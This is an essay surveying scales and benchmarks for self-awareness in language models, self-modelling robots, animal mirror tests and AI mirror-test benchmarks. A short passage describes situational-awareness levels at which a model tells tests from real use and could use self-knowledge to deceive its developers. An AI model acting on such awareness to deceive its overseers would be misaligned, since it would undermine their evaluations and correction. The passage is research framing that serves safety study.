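Language models can state facts about themselves, so the scales for them can start with a question that Baxter could not answer. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, define five levels of situational awareness, meaning an AI system's understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in:

- Level 1, self-recognition. The system can identify itself as an AI or a language model.
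- Level 2, context recognition. It can tell different situations apart, such as a test and real use.
- Level 3, training awareness. It understands properties of its own training procedure, its reward signals and the constraints on its design.
- Level 4, strategic awareness. It reasons about how its outputs will affect its own future, for instance whether its developers will modify it.
- Level 5, self-modelling. It predicts its own behaviour, represents the limits of its own reasoning and works out what it would do in other circumstances.

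The authors worry that any general improvement in reasoning will move models up this scale, because the rules of logic apply to premises about oneself as they do to any others. They set a safety threshold between Levels 3 and 4, since a system above it could use what it knows to deceive its developers. They rate leading models as robust at Level 1 and emerging at Level 2, but they base this on evaluations from 2024.

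Sahoo and colleagues give an example of how a model might reach Level 3. The model infers that it was probably trained on human feedback, because systems trained that way strongly match people's preferences and it consistently does so too. They label this *modus ponens*, which derives Q from "if P then Q" and P. But the argument derives P from "if P then Q" and Q, which is not a valid deduction. The conclusion may still be a reasonable guess at the best explanation, though a model that had only learned to imitate another chatbot's answers could make the same guess and be wrong.

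They also hold that each level builds on the one below. This is doubtful, and the order makes more sense as a ranking by risk. The model of Chen and Tan's robot arm predicts where the arm will go, yet the arm has none of the first four levels. A language model might have some of Level 3 because its instructions describe its training, yet be unable to tell a test from real use.

Sahoo and colleagues propose a "Mirror Test", a set of tests for developers to run before and after every improvement in reasoning. The parts they describe correspond to the first four levels, and they have not run any of them.

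### The Autonomous Agency Scale

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates how far AI systems act on their own initiative. Self-awareness is one of its seven dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 is inactivity. At Level 1, a system has no internal model of its capabilities or identity, and at Level 2, it recites built-in facts about itself. At Level 3, it has an accurate model of its current state and what it can do in its situation. At Level 4, it "actively defends a coherent, continuous identity" and reflects on its own thinking. At Level 5, it has full introspective access to its own architecture and changes its self-model.

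A chatbot that says "I am an AI" would satisfy Level 1 of Sahoo and colleagues' scale, though it might only be reciting a fact. A chatbot might also meet Level 4 while representing nothing true about itself, if developers instructed it to insist on an invented identity and it defended that identity consistently. No human meets Level 5, the highest level, because nobody can introspect on the wiring of their own brain.

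Presgraves gives each level a pass-or-fail condition and scores every system's behaviour twice, once in use and once when idle. A companion program called Airi scored 3 for self-awareness both times. The other five systems, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, scored 2 in use, and four of them scored 0 when idle. Presgraves was the only rater and is also Airi's developer, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The ratings of Airi are based on about eleven months of interaction, and those of the other systems mostly on public documentation. The ratings illustrate how the scale works but are poor evidence of how the systems compare.

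### Kinds of awareness and a test set

*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts awareness by what a system is aware of instead of by level. Metacognition is awareness of one's own thinking, self-awareness is awareness of oneself, social awareness is awareness of other agents, and situational awareness is awareness of the rest of the environment. A system gets a separate score for each kind, and no kind ranks above another.

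Some of the same researchers then turned the taxonomy into a test set. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, divided the four kinds into 15 functions and tested 18 language models, none newer than August 2025, on 14,381 items. Four of the functions belong to self-awareness:

- Knowledge boundary. The model answers a difficult question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows how to solve it.
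- Minimal self. It answers questions such as whether it needs three meals a day to live.
- Self-recognition. It distinguishes text that it wrote from text that a person wrote.
- Self-image. It names its favourite flower, for instance, in ten separate sessions, and scores higher if its answers agree.

Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. Awareness scores did not simply follow general ability. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model had nearly identical ratings for general chat quality, but their awareness scores differed by 24.2 points.

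The researchers also gave 153 of the items to 12 engineers, 12 PhD students and 12 high-school students. The groups' average scores ranged from 62.7 to 66.7. On the same items, the best model scored 66.8 and the median model 57.9. The gap between people and models was widest in self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group outscored the median model by 50.6 per cent.

Much of that gap may come from how the researchers scored people. They left out the minimal-self and self-image tests for people because the questions did not transfer. They also gave all 36 participants 100 per cent for self-recognition, after three people in a pilot study made no mistakes. They therefore measured only one part of self-awareness, knowledge boundary, in the human participants.

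The minimal-self test comes closest to measuring whether a model knows what kind of thing it is. The models averaged about 81 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the instructions specified that "you" meant the AI itself, which gave the models the link that Perry lacked in the supermarket. Li and colleagues suspect that the models were also helped by safety training and by some developers' standing instructions to deny having human-like experience.

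The self-image test is weaker because a recording that always named the same flower would get full marks. Models with higher overall scores tended to be less consistent.

AwarenessBench also includes a test called stage judgement, which it classifies as situational awareness. The model reads a passage and decides whether it would encounter such a text in training, testing or ordinary use. The median model outperformed the human groups only on this function. People could take the test too, which suggests that it doesn't require first-person knowledge and that familiarity with the texts AI developers use would be enough.

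The taxonomy and the test set also differ on the minimum for self-awareness. In the earlier review, Li and colleagues require a system to combine its senses, including the sense of its own body, into one coherent identity. No test in AwarenessBench involves a body, so a chatbot could do very well on it without meeting that requirement.

### Where the scales disagree

| Scale | Lowest step | Highest step | Tests | Knowledge of training |
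|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational self-awareness (Chen and colleagues) | Knowledge of present stimuli | Knowledge of one's own levels of awareness | Definitions, with no test for each level | None |
| Robot levels (AlQallaf) | Working body and sensors | Level 2 as built, Level 5 in Rochat's scheme | Run for Levels 1 and 2 | None |
| Textual mirror (Oktar and colleagues) | Treating the reflection as somebody else | Understanding that one is an agent in a digital world | Proposed | None, though Level 4 is knowing that one is a program |
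| Situational awareness (Sahoo and colleagues) | Identifying oneself as an AI | Self-modelling | Proposed for Levels 1 to 4 | Level 3 |
| Autonomous Agency Scale (Presgraves) | Inactivity | Full access to one's own architecture | A condition for each level, applied by one rater | None |
| AwarenessBench (Li and colleagues) | No order | No order | Run for all 15 functions | Partial, through stage judgement |

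The level numbers on different scales have little in common, and self-models are an example. Baxter has one at Level 0, because the software that plans its movements uses a description of its joints. Sahoo and colleagues make self-modelling the highest level of their scale. Baxter's self-model predicts where its hand will go, while the kind they describe predicts answers and mistakes. Baxter would fail the first level of their scale because it cannot say that it is a robot.

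The shortage of tests makes claims about the order of levels hard to check. To find out whether Level 3 of a scale depends on Level 2, researchers would need a separate test for each, and would then look for systems that pass the Level 3 test but fail the Level 2 test. AwarenessBench has a test for every function but does not order them. MirrorBench, a four-tier mirror test for AI models, is closer to what is needed.

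Only Sahoo and colleagues give a system's knowledge of its own training a separate level. AwarenessBench puts a model's knowledge that it is software under self-awareness, and its recognition of the stages of development under situational awareness. Neither category covers how training changed the model's dispositions. Completing AlQallaf's robot scale would not fill this gap, because the Rochat levels it follows leave out knowledge of one's own training.

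## The bodily self and learned self-models in robots

Robots have come closer to the ecological self than to any of Neisser's other four kinds of self-knowledge. A machine has an ecological self to the extent that it senses its own body and position as it moves, and uses that information to act. This involves the abilities at Rochat's first two levels. At Level 1, the machine can tell changes it causes from other changes. At Level 2, it can locate its body relative to other objects, for instance by working out whether its arm can reach a cup without hitting the shelf.

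A machine can recognize its own movements without having a model of its body, or have the model without that ability. A robot might detect that it is moving something in the camera image without being able to estimate how far away its hand is. An industrial arm that works alone in a cage might have an accurate model of its own shape but never need to distinguish its movements from anyone else's.

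### Detecting one's own movements

Level 1 usually depends on a forward model, which predicts the next sensor reading from the current state and the motor command. If the prediction is nearly right, the robot probably caused the change. Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, replace the question "is that me?" with "did I generate those sensors values?" As their humanoid robot gathers evidence over time, each accurate prediction raises the probability that the moving thing is its own body, and a large error greatly lowers it.

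People seem to make such predictions too. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants moved one robot with their left hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their right hand. The stroke tickled more when it came later than the movement or followed a different path. This suggests the brain dampens sensations it can predict from its own commands.

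As an example of the calculation, suppose a robot's camera shows two objects, A and B, moving along a shelf. A is the robot's hand and B is a box on a conveyor belt, but the robot does not yet know which is which. By practising alone, it has learned that the command "right" moves its hand 2 cm to the right and "left" moves it 2 cm to the left. It now sends four commands (movements to the right are positive, and all distances are in centimetres):

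| Command | Predicted movement | A moves | Error for A | B moves | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +2 | +2.1 | 0.1 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Left | −2 | −1.8 | 0.2 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| Left | −2 | −2.2 | −0.2 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| Right | +2 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +2.0 | 0 |

After the first command, the box looks like the better candidate. By the end, the squared errors add up to 0.10 for A and 32 for B. If the robot's prediction errors normally follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, A's movements are more than 8 million times as likely as B's under the forward model. If the robot had kept moving right instead of varying its commands, it could not have told its hand from the box.

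However, a small prediction error is not enough to distinguish the hand from other objects, because a robot that models the whole scene will soon predict the box as well as its hand, and a wall better than either. Knowing the commands improves the robot's predictions for the hand but not for the box. Without the commands, the best constant guess for A is that it stays still, and the average squared error is about 4 instead of 0.025.

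Some robots have relied on simpler cues, such as appearance and timing. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) distinguishes robots that learn what their hand looks like from those that match what they see to their motor signals. Appearance doesn't help a robot recognize itself when an identical robot works beside it. Timing may not be enough either. Georgie and colleagues describe a humanoid that learned the usual delay between sending a command and seeing its arm move, then used it to find its own body parts. Oktar and colleagues point out in *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) that two robots of the same make have very similar delays. If both started to move at the same moment, the delay would not distinguish them.

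Chen and colleagues' humanoid instead matches body outlines to its joint readings, so it can identify its own body from a single moment. But if a person lifted the robot's arm, the readings would still match the picture, even though the robot had not commanded the movement. Psychologists make a similar distinction between the sense of ownership, that this body is mine, and the sense of agency, that I am causing this movement. A forward model that starts from commands detects agency, so it would miss a limb with a broken motor, which is still part of the robot's body but no longer responds to commands.

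### Robots that learn their own shape

In 2006, a team at Cornell University that included the engineer Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that inferred its own shape from how its body tilted when it moved. It had eight motorized joints and no camera. After a first random movement, the robot generated 15 simulated bodies that might explain the tilt. It then looked for the movement for which these candidates' predicted tilts differed most, performed it and revised the candidates. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to plan a way of walking.

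The robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 when it moved at random. When the team removed part of a leg, the robot estimated the length of the remaining 9.7 cm with an average error of 2.2 cm, and it found a new way of walking. The engineers had specified in advance the kinds of body it could consider.

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where he and Robert Kwiatkowski replaced the simulated bodies with a neural network. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reports that their four-jointed arm made about 1,000 random movements and then trained for less than 35 hours. The resulting self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm. The arm picked up objects and put them in a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44 per cent of the time when it relied on the self-model alone.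 The robot learned how its joints moved its gripper, so Evarts's statement that it "learns what it is" overstates the result.

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) modelled a robot arm's whole body, because a model of the gripper alone cannot keep the elbow from hitting something. They used five depth cameras and 7,888 recorded poses. Their network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and gives the distance from that point to the robot's surface. To touch a ball, the robot searches for joint angles that make this distance zero at a point on the ball's surface. To avoid an obstacle, it rejects any pose in which it would touch the obstacle. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace.

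The robot can also use the same model to diagnose damage. When the researchers unplugged a motor, the arm's shape no longer matched the model's prediction. The robot then searched for the joint angles that would explain the shape the cameras recorded. One joint always came out at about 90 degrees, whatever the command, which identified it as the broken one. After 50 new observations and about eight minutes of further training, the model fitted the damaged body.

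*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* reduced the equipment to one ordinary camera. Its network predicts the robot's silhouette in a given pose and is trained until its predictions match the real silhouettes. The researchers collected 12,000 small images for this, and the finished model took up only 333 kilobytes. The method needed clean silhouettes against a white background. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tries to remove this requirement by filtering out noise and clutter.

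In 2026, researchers extended these models to more complicated bodies and to rooms shared with other bodies. Chen and colleagues' humanoid, which has 29 joints, learned its shape with another body in view. It brought its hand close enough to a small lamp to switch it on in 44 of 50 trials, and succeeded in 10 of 14 when it had to reach through a hole in a board. Its self-model covers only geometry, not weight or balance, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's whole-body movements.

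Chen and Tan warn that a model can fit images well and still have the joints wrong. They used separate measurements of the position of the arm's end to find each joint's axis of rotation. In simulation, a quadruped with twelve joints was able to walk using a model of this kind.

These robots have only part of Level 2. Their models predict where the body will be, but the robots often depend on people to tell them where everything else is. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, for example, the researchers gave the planner the position and size of every obstacle. The robots also learned about themselves from cameras mounted outside their bodies, whereas Neisser's walker perceives their own position from the way the scene flows past their eyes.

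### MARTI-5, a program that looks for itself

Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, describe a program that separates itself from its world explicitly. It plays the video games Pong and Breakout, and its input is the 128 bytes of the game console's memory. At first it has no information about which of these numbers describe its own paddle. It takes the tenth of them that change most as candidates, and measures how much its last action helps to predict each one:

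PMI = log₂ [ P(next value | current value, last action) / P(next value | current value) ]

This quantity, pointwise mutual information, is measured in bits. Suppose the robot at the shelf sends "right" and "left" equally often, and its hand always moves as commanded. The probability of the hand's next movement is 1 with knowledge of the command and ½ without it, which gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The box moves right whatever the command, which gives 0 bits. MARTI-5 keeps a candidate if the average over several thousand steps is at least 1 bit. In Pong, its own paddle meets this threshold but its opponent's does not.

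Because the threshold is fixed, the result depends on how the agent behaves as well as on what belongs to it. A robot that sent the command "right" nine times out of ten would get only about 0.47 bits of information from its hand, even if the hand followed every command, and would wrongly conclude that the hand was not its own.

Once MARTI-5 has found its paddle, one group of modules chooses the most promising next state of the game. A second group then votes for the action most likely to put the paddle where that state requires it. After 50,000 games, the program lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, while its predecessor, which did not look for itself, had lost by 15.8. MARTI-5 scored 50 at Breakout, compared with 31 for an average human. Humans lose at Pong by only 3 points in Pivovarov and Shumsky's own table, although the two write that MARTI-5 outperforms humans at that game too.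 DQN, a neural network from 2015 with no separate procedure for finding itself, did far better at both games, so good play does not require such a procedure, although it may have helped MARTI-5.

Self-identification matters more when it is unclear which character one controls. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023) designed simple video games in which players had to work out which of several candidates was them. The 124 human players were nearly optimal at this, but well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were not. An agent that has always controlled the same object, such as a paddle, may have had no reason to learn how to identify itself.

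Pivovarov and Shumsky expect critics to say that their program merely locates the agent. They reply that a Pong player is only a paddle, so nothing else in the game could be the self. This is reasonable for Pong, but in a richer world their test would detect what the agent controls rather than its body, so it would count a mouse pointer as part of the self but miss a robot's jammed elbow.

### Thermostats, drones, policies and tools

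An ordinary thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off. It has no self-model, because it represents only the room and predicts nothing. A thermostat that learns how quickly its heater warms the house is a less clear case. It has a forward model, so it could detect that the room is warming faster than the heater alone would warm it, and attribute the difference to sunshine. This is a very simple form of Level 1. The thermostat has no form of Level 2, because it does not represent where anything is.

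A drone's position filter represents where the drone is. It predicts the drone's new position from the old one and the motor commands, and corrects the prediction with a satellite reading. For example, the filter might predict that the drone is 10 metres from the launch point when the satellite reading is 12 metres. If it gives the prediction three times as much weight as the reading, its new estimate is 10.5 metres. The flight controller steers by this estimate, so the filter contains a self-model. This is rarely a sensorimotor self-model, because engineers usually write the filter's equations by hand.

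Other robots steer well without a separate self-model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for something like a self-model inside an ordinary policy. They repeatedly trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and grouped the neurons that tended to be active together. The largest group changed less than the others when the robot switched tasks, and no comparable group appeared in robots that learned only to walk. Disabling this group also did more harm than disabling other neurons when the robot learned a new behaviour. The pattern recurred in a six-legged robot and a robot arm.

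The researchers call this group a "self" because "the only commonality to every task is the agent itself". But gravity, the floor and the simulator's physics were also the same in every task, and the neurons might encode those. Changing the floor while keeping the body the same, and then doing the reverse, could test this. So far, the experiments show that the group is important for control, but not that it represents the body.

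A robot may also need a self-model only while it is learning. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfWAM*, trained a policy for a two-armed robot to choose actions and also to predict how the robot's outline would move in the camera image. After training, the robot acts without making these predictions, although what it learned from making them may still affect how it acts. It succeeded in 92.62 per cent of simulated trials, compared with 91.84 per cent for an earlier system that did not predict outlines. The difference is small and may have another cause, because the new system also used the robot's action when predicting future images.

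Attaching or removing a tool can make a robot's self-model wrong. When Chen and colleagues attached a plastic stick to the end of their five-camera arm, the robot detected that its modeled shape was wrong although its joints were moving as commanded. After further training, its self-model included the stick. This is correct by Neisser's criterion, because the robot controls the stick as it controls its gripper. But once somebody removes the stick, the model is wrong and the robot has to learn its shape again. *Know Your Body* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by storing a model of the robot's permanent body separately from its current state. When the robot changes its grip, it discards the record of how the object was attached and keeps the model of its fingers. The two approaches may work equally well for planning a single reach, but only the second represents the difference between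 an arm and an object it is holding.

### What makes a model of a body a model of oneself

Suppose somebody on the ground runs a copy of the drone's filter on a laptop, with the same commands and satellite readings. The two filters contain the same numbers, but only the one in the drone is a self-model, so the difference must lie in the model's role in control. A body model is a self-model if the system uses it to guide the body it represents.

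On this view, a model is a robot's self-model if the robot uses it to control its own body, regardless of where the model came from or whether it is accurate. Suppose unit 14 copied a body model that unit 9 had learned. If unit 14 used the copy to steer its own arm, the copy would be unit 14's self-model, though it would be wrong wherever the two arms differed. If unit 14 used it only to keep out of unit 9's way, it would be a model of another robot. Similarly, the message that unit 14 has a worn left wheel becomes self-knowledge when unit 14 starts to allow for the wheel when driving.

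One objection is that a model can play this role without any "me". The drone's controller can move only one drone, so its equations need a position but don't have to represent whose position it is. Prescott accepts a similar point about the core self, his term for what Neisser called the ecological self. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he describes it as an organization that tends to distinguish, control and preserve portions of the world, and says that having one does not require self-awareness.

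The objection is right about explicit self-awareness, since none of these robots needs to think about itself to use its model. Columbia Engineering quotes Lipson as calling self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and also "trivial compared to that of humans", which is fair if he means the implicit kind. Still, a self-model used for control differs from a mere description because it is connected to the robot's own actions. Perry had to realize that he was the shopper with the torn sack before he changed what he was doing. A drone corrects its course when its estimate of its position changes, without having to work out whose position it is, because its designers connected the estimate to the drone's own controls.

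Something closer to a "me" is useful when a robot has to identify its own body among several. Chen and colleagues' humanoid, for instance, can pick the wrong one. But it only has to choose an outline, which it can do without any concept of a self or a robot. Even a perfect model of its body would not show whether the robot had learned the model or an engineer had typed it in, because the joint axes would be the same either way.

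## Recognizing oneself in a mirror

A mirror makes a body appear where it isn't. A person who sees a smudge on their reflection's forehead and then wipes their own has recognized the reflection as their own body. This is identification, Level 3 of Rochat's scheme. A robot that steers its arm with a learned body model may never need this ability, because the arm only ever appears in one place. According to *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, passing a mark test plausibly requires awareness of one's own body as an object that persists in the world.

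### From a touch to a self-concept

Gallup gave his chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror, then anaesthetized them and put red dye on an eyebrow and an ear. After waking, they used the mirror to reach for the marks. To conclude from this that a chimpanzee has a concept of itself, one needs three premises:

1. The chimpanzee touches the mark because it has seen it in the mirror.
2. It could not use the mirror in this way without taking the reflection to be its own body.
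3. It could not take the reflection to be its own body without having a concept of itself.

Gallup later concluded that animals that pass the mirror test have senses of continuity, agency and identity, according to Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*. He thought these senses came with the ability to think about one's past and future, attribute mental states to others and reflect on death.

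The first premise has held up fairly well for chimpanzees. In 1994 Cecilia Heyes attributed their responses to the anaesthetic, and Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues answered that objection in 1997. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, adds that chimpanzees hardly need a mark, since they used his sunglasses as a mirror to look inside their mouths, feeling their teeth with a finger as they watched.

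Rhesus monkeys are a harder case because they touch a purely visual mark only after training. In one experiment, researchers shone painful laser beams on monkeys' faces in front of a mirror and rewarded the monkeys with food. After thousands of trials, the monkeys touched dye marks on their own faces, but they also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys. They had learned to touch marks, which is a reason to doubt the second premise. De Waal compares such results to the literary talent of a monkey trained to type a line of *Hamlet*. He accepts only an untrained response to a mark the animal cannot feel, and only if the animal has already stopped treating its reflection as a companion or rival.

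An untrained animal could also pass the mirror test without recognizing itself. *Robot in the mirror* points out that the animal might mistake its reflection for another animal with a mark on its forehead and check whether it has one too.

The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed two accounts of how an animal might recognize its reflection. In the first, the animal can match the movements it feels to how they would look from outside, and it understands that mirrors show what is in front of them. In the second, the animal sees its hand in the mirror, knows that the hand is attached to its body and that mirrors are accurate, and infers that the mirror shows its body too. Mitchell considered the abilities in the second account necessary and sufficient for self-recognition, and thought those in the first only make it likely.

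If matching movements is enough for an animal to recognize itself in a mirror, the third premise is true only in a weak sense. The psychologist Alain Morin distinguishes public self-awareness, which concerns one's visible body and behaviour, from private self-awareness, which concerns one's emotions, sensations and goals. An animal could match its movements to a reflection using public information alone. It would then have a concept of itself only in the sense that it represents a certain body as its own, and it would not follow that it understands death or other minds.

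### A fish that scrapes its throat

In 2019 Kohda and others reported that the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, passes the mark test. They injected a coloured mark under the skin of the throat, and the fish scraped their throats on a surface when they could see the mark in a mirror. The fish did not do this without a mirror or when the mark was colourless.

De Waal was not convinced. Many fish scrape themselves without a mirror, and a cleaner wrasse might be reacting to what looks like another fish with a parasite. The injection may also hurt. The colourless marks showed that the feeling alone did not cause the scraping, but the fish may still have needed it. Rhesus monkeys likewise use a mirror to groom around surgical implants in their heads, which are probably painful. De Waal placed the fish with the monkeys, below the apes.

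De Waal thinks self-awareness comes in degrees, whereas Gallup holds that only a few species have a concept of themselves. De Waal argues that every animal needs some sense of itself, as a monkey does when it judges whether a branch will hold its weight. Some animals that fail the mark test still treat their reflection differently from a stranger. In one study, female capuchin monkeys made eye contact with their reflection about 38 times as often as with an unfamiliar monkey.

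Later experiments answer some of his objections to the fish study. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* (Kohda, Bshary and colleagues, 2023) tested the fish with photographs. Before they had any experience with mirrors, the fish often attacked pictures of both themselves and strangers. After passing the mirror test, they became less aggressive towards their own picture, and towards their own face on a stranger's body, but not towards strangers' faces. The researchers then showed unmarked fish a photograph with a brown mark, resembling a parasite, painted on the throat. The fish scraped their own throats if the picture was of themselves, but not if it was of a stranger. They could not have been reacting to the feel of a mark, since they had none, and seeing one on another fish was not enough to make them scrape.

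A photograph doesn't move, so the fish could not have been matching movements. Kohda and colleagues conclude that the fish have a mental image of their own face and therefore private self-awareness. Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replies that some unknown mechanism without imagery might explain the results, and that an image of one's face would be only a tiny part of private self-awareness. The second point seems right. A fish could learn from matching movements which face goes with its own body, and later recognize that face in a still picture. This identification need not involve any awareness of emotions or goals.

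In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Seven of them attacked their reflection at first. All nine then watched it while they tilted or swam away, apparently to test whether it moved with them. Six tried to scrape the mark off within two hours. Sogawa and colleagues argue that this is too fast for learning by association, so the fish must already have had a sense of self. Speed alone doesn't establish a prior sense of self, since a robot has learned to tell its own movements from people's in four minutes.

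The fish results also show that failing the test can mean little. Of 38 fish given brown marks, which look like parasites, 37 passed, but none of the ten given blue or green marks of the same material in the same place did. Those ten may have had no reason to care about the mark, like some of the children who left the mark on their foreheads alone. Kohda and colleagues suspect that many species have failed for similar reasons. Gorillas usually fail, possibly because they avoid looking at faces, but Koko, a gorilla raised by people, passed. Even among great apes, elephants and magpies, only about 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass.

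Kohda and colleagues therefore reject de Waal's intermediate grades and suggest that the early ancestors of all vertebrates had private self-awareness. They agree with him that any animal that moves about needs an ecological self, but disagree about how many animals can also identify themselves.

### Three robots

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) built a robot to test whether matching movements is enough to recognize oneself in a mirror. The robot, Nico, has a head and arm proportioned like a one-year-old's. It compares three explanations for each moving thing it sees. The first is that the thing is an inanimate object, which is assumed to move only at random. The second is that it is Nico's own arm, which usually moves when its motors run. The third is that it is another person, whose body is modeled like Nico's own, except that Nico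 cannot observe what drives it and has to infer this from the movement.

Nico learned three probabilities by watching its arm for four minutes without a mirror. All three started at 0.5. By the end, its estimated probability of seeing its arm move was 0.73 when its motors were running and 0.11 when they were not. For an inanimate object, the estimated probability of movement was 0.02. Nico multiplies the probabilities of successive observations to calculate how well each explanation fits.

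When Nico first sees something, it assumes that the thing is eight times as likely to be inanimate as to be itself. If the thing moves while its motors are running, the evidence favours "self" over "inanimate" by about 36 to 1 (0.73 to 0.02), which makes "self" about four and a half times as likely. A person may also happen to move at that moment, but will sooner or later move while Nico's arm is at rest, when the arm itself rarely appears to move. In all 20 trials, Nico classified its reflection as "self", usually after one sweep of its arm, and the experimenter as "other", even while he was juggling.

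Gold and Scassellati built in the three explanations and the category "self", and Nico learned only the probabilities. Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot* quotes Scassellati as calling the method "this dumb simple algorithm". Gold and Scassellati conclude that self-recognition does not require social understanding, and acknowledge that Nico did not take a full mark test. Nico also classifies its arm and the reflected arm as two instances of "self", but does not work out that the second is an image of the first. It therefore detects its own movements in the mirror, which is closer to Rochat's Level 1 than to identification.

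Nico later learned to work out where objects were from their reflections. Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* quotes Justin Hart, who ran that project, as saying that this tested spatial reasoning and was not Gallup's test. *BrainCog* (2022) describes three identical robots that moved their arms in front of a mirror at the same time, each finding its own reflection by predicting the angle of its arm from its own movement.

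*Robot in the mirror*, by Matej Hoffmann and colleagues, describes how a small humanoid robot, a Nao, finds a mark on its own face in a mirror. The robot learned what its face looks like from 800 pictures of its reflection. Given the position of its head, a neural network predicts the picture the robot should see. The robot compares this with the real picture and looks for the largest region that differs more than usual. Its eyes always look slightly different from the prediction, and without a correction for such usual differences, the robot mistook much of its face for a mark. When somebody stuck a coloured note on its face, the robot found the note and reached for it.

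The Nao learned what it looks like and how to reach for its face, but the researchers gave it a good deal of help with reaching. They moved its arm by hand to various places on its face, and a second network learned which arm position went with each place in the camera image. They also programmed the robot to assume that the face in the mirror was its own. If it saw a matching robot with a note on its forehead through a window, the Nao would presumably reach for its own forehead. It behaves as a child does in the mark test, but without working out that the reflection is its own, which is what the test is meant to detect.

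In 2021 Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella described a robot that passes a mirror test by using "inner speech", reasoning in words about what it perceives. This resembles Mitchell's second account, where recognition is a conclusion. In *MirrorBench* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues group the robot with other systems that rely on logic or language. They observe that robot mirror studies usually simplify the test or supply much of the necessary knowledge in advance. If designers give a robot its concepts and rules of inference, it has to learn very little to recognize itself.

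### MirrorBench and its four tiers

General-purpose AI models were not designed to recognize themselves, so if one passed a mirror test, it would be harder to attribute the result to an engineer building in the answer. Guo and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The models all dated from 2025 or earlier and included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

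Each model controlled the hand of a simulated body that faced a mirror. It had to bring the hand to a mark on the body by moving it one step at a time in one of six directions. The scenes were the same in all four tiers, but the instructions contained progressively fewer hints. The success rates of the three models that did best in the first two tiers were:

| Tier | Hints in the instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
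|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror, and here is how to reason about it | 50% | 44% | 19% |
| 1 | There is a mirror | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| 2 | No mention of the mirror | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | No mention of the mirror, or that the mark is on the model's own body | 3% | 0% | 0% |

People succeeded every time. No model succeeded in tier 2, and in tier 3 only Gemini 2.5 Pro did, 3 per cent of the time. That rate is hard to distinguish from luck, because a program that moved the hand at random succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time.

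Guo and colleagues regard the tiers as a progression from perception to self-representation, so that success at one tier implies competence at those below. The results fit this only loosely. GPT-4.1 did better in tier 1 than in tier 0, even though it had more help in tier 0, and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the hand in the right direction somewhat more often in tier 3 than in tier 2. The tiers mainly measure how much help a model needs with one task. The instructions for tier 2 leave out a fact about the room rather than the model, and only the step from tier 2 to tier 3 removes information about the self. Scores in tier 2 were already so low that this last step could hardly make a difference.

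The errors suggest a spatial problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved the hand closer to the mark in 67 per cent of its steps in tier 0 but in only 27 per cent in tier 2, whereas random movement did so in about half. A model that had no idea where the mark was should do about as well as chance, so doing much worse suggests that it was steering towards the wrong place. Guo and colleagues found that models persistently reached for the body in the mirror instead of the physical one. Putting the mark on a vase beside the body would help to show whether the models have trouble with mirrors or with recognizing themselves. If they reached for the reflected vase just as often, the trouble would be with mirrors.

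### Finding the colour of one's own body

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce et al., 2026) tested vision-language models that each controlled a simulated humanoid whose body the model could not see directly. In a room with a mirror and three coloured cubes, the model had to find out its own colour and walk to the matching cube. Choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Each model had 21 trials in each condition, so one trial changes a score by almost 0.05.

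They repeated the task without the mirror, with a false statement about the model's colour in its standing instructions, and with up to six other robots moving around. These are the proportions of trials in which each model chose the right cube:

| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False colour | Other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
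| Gemma 4 26B | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
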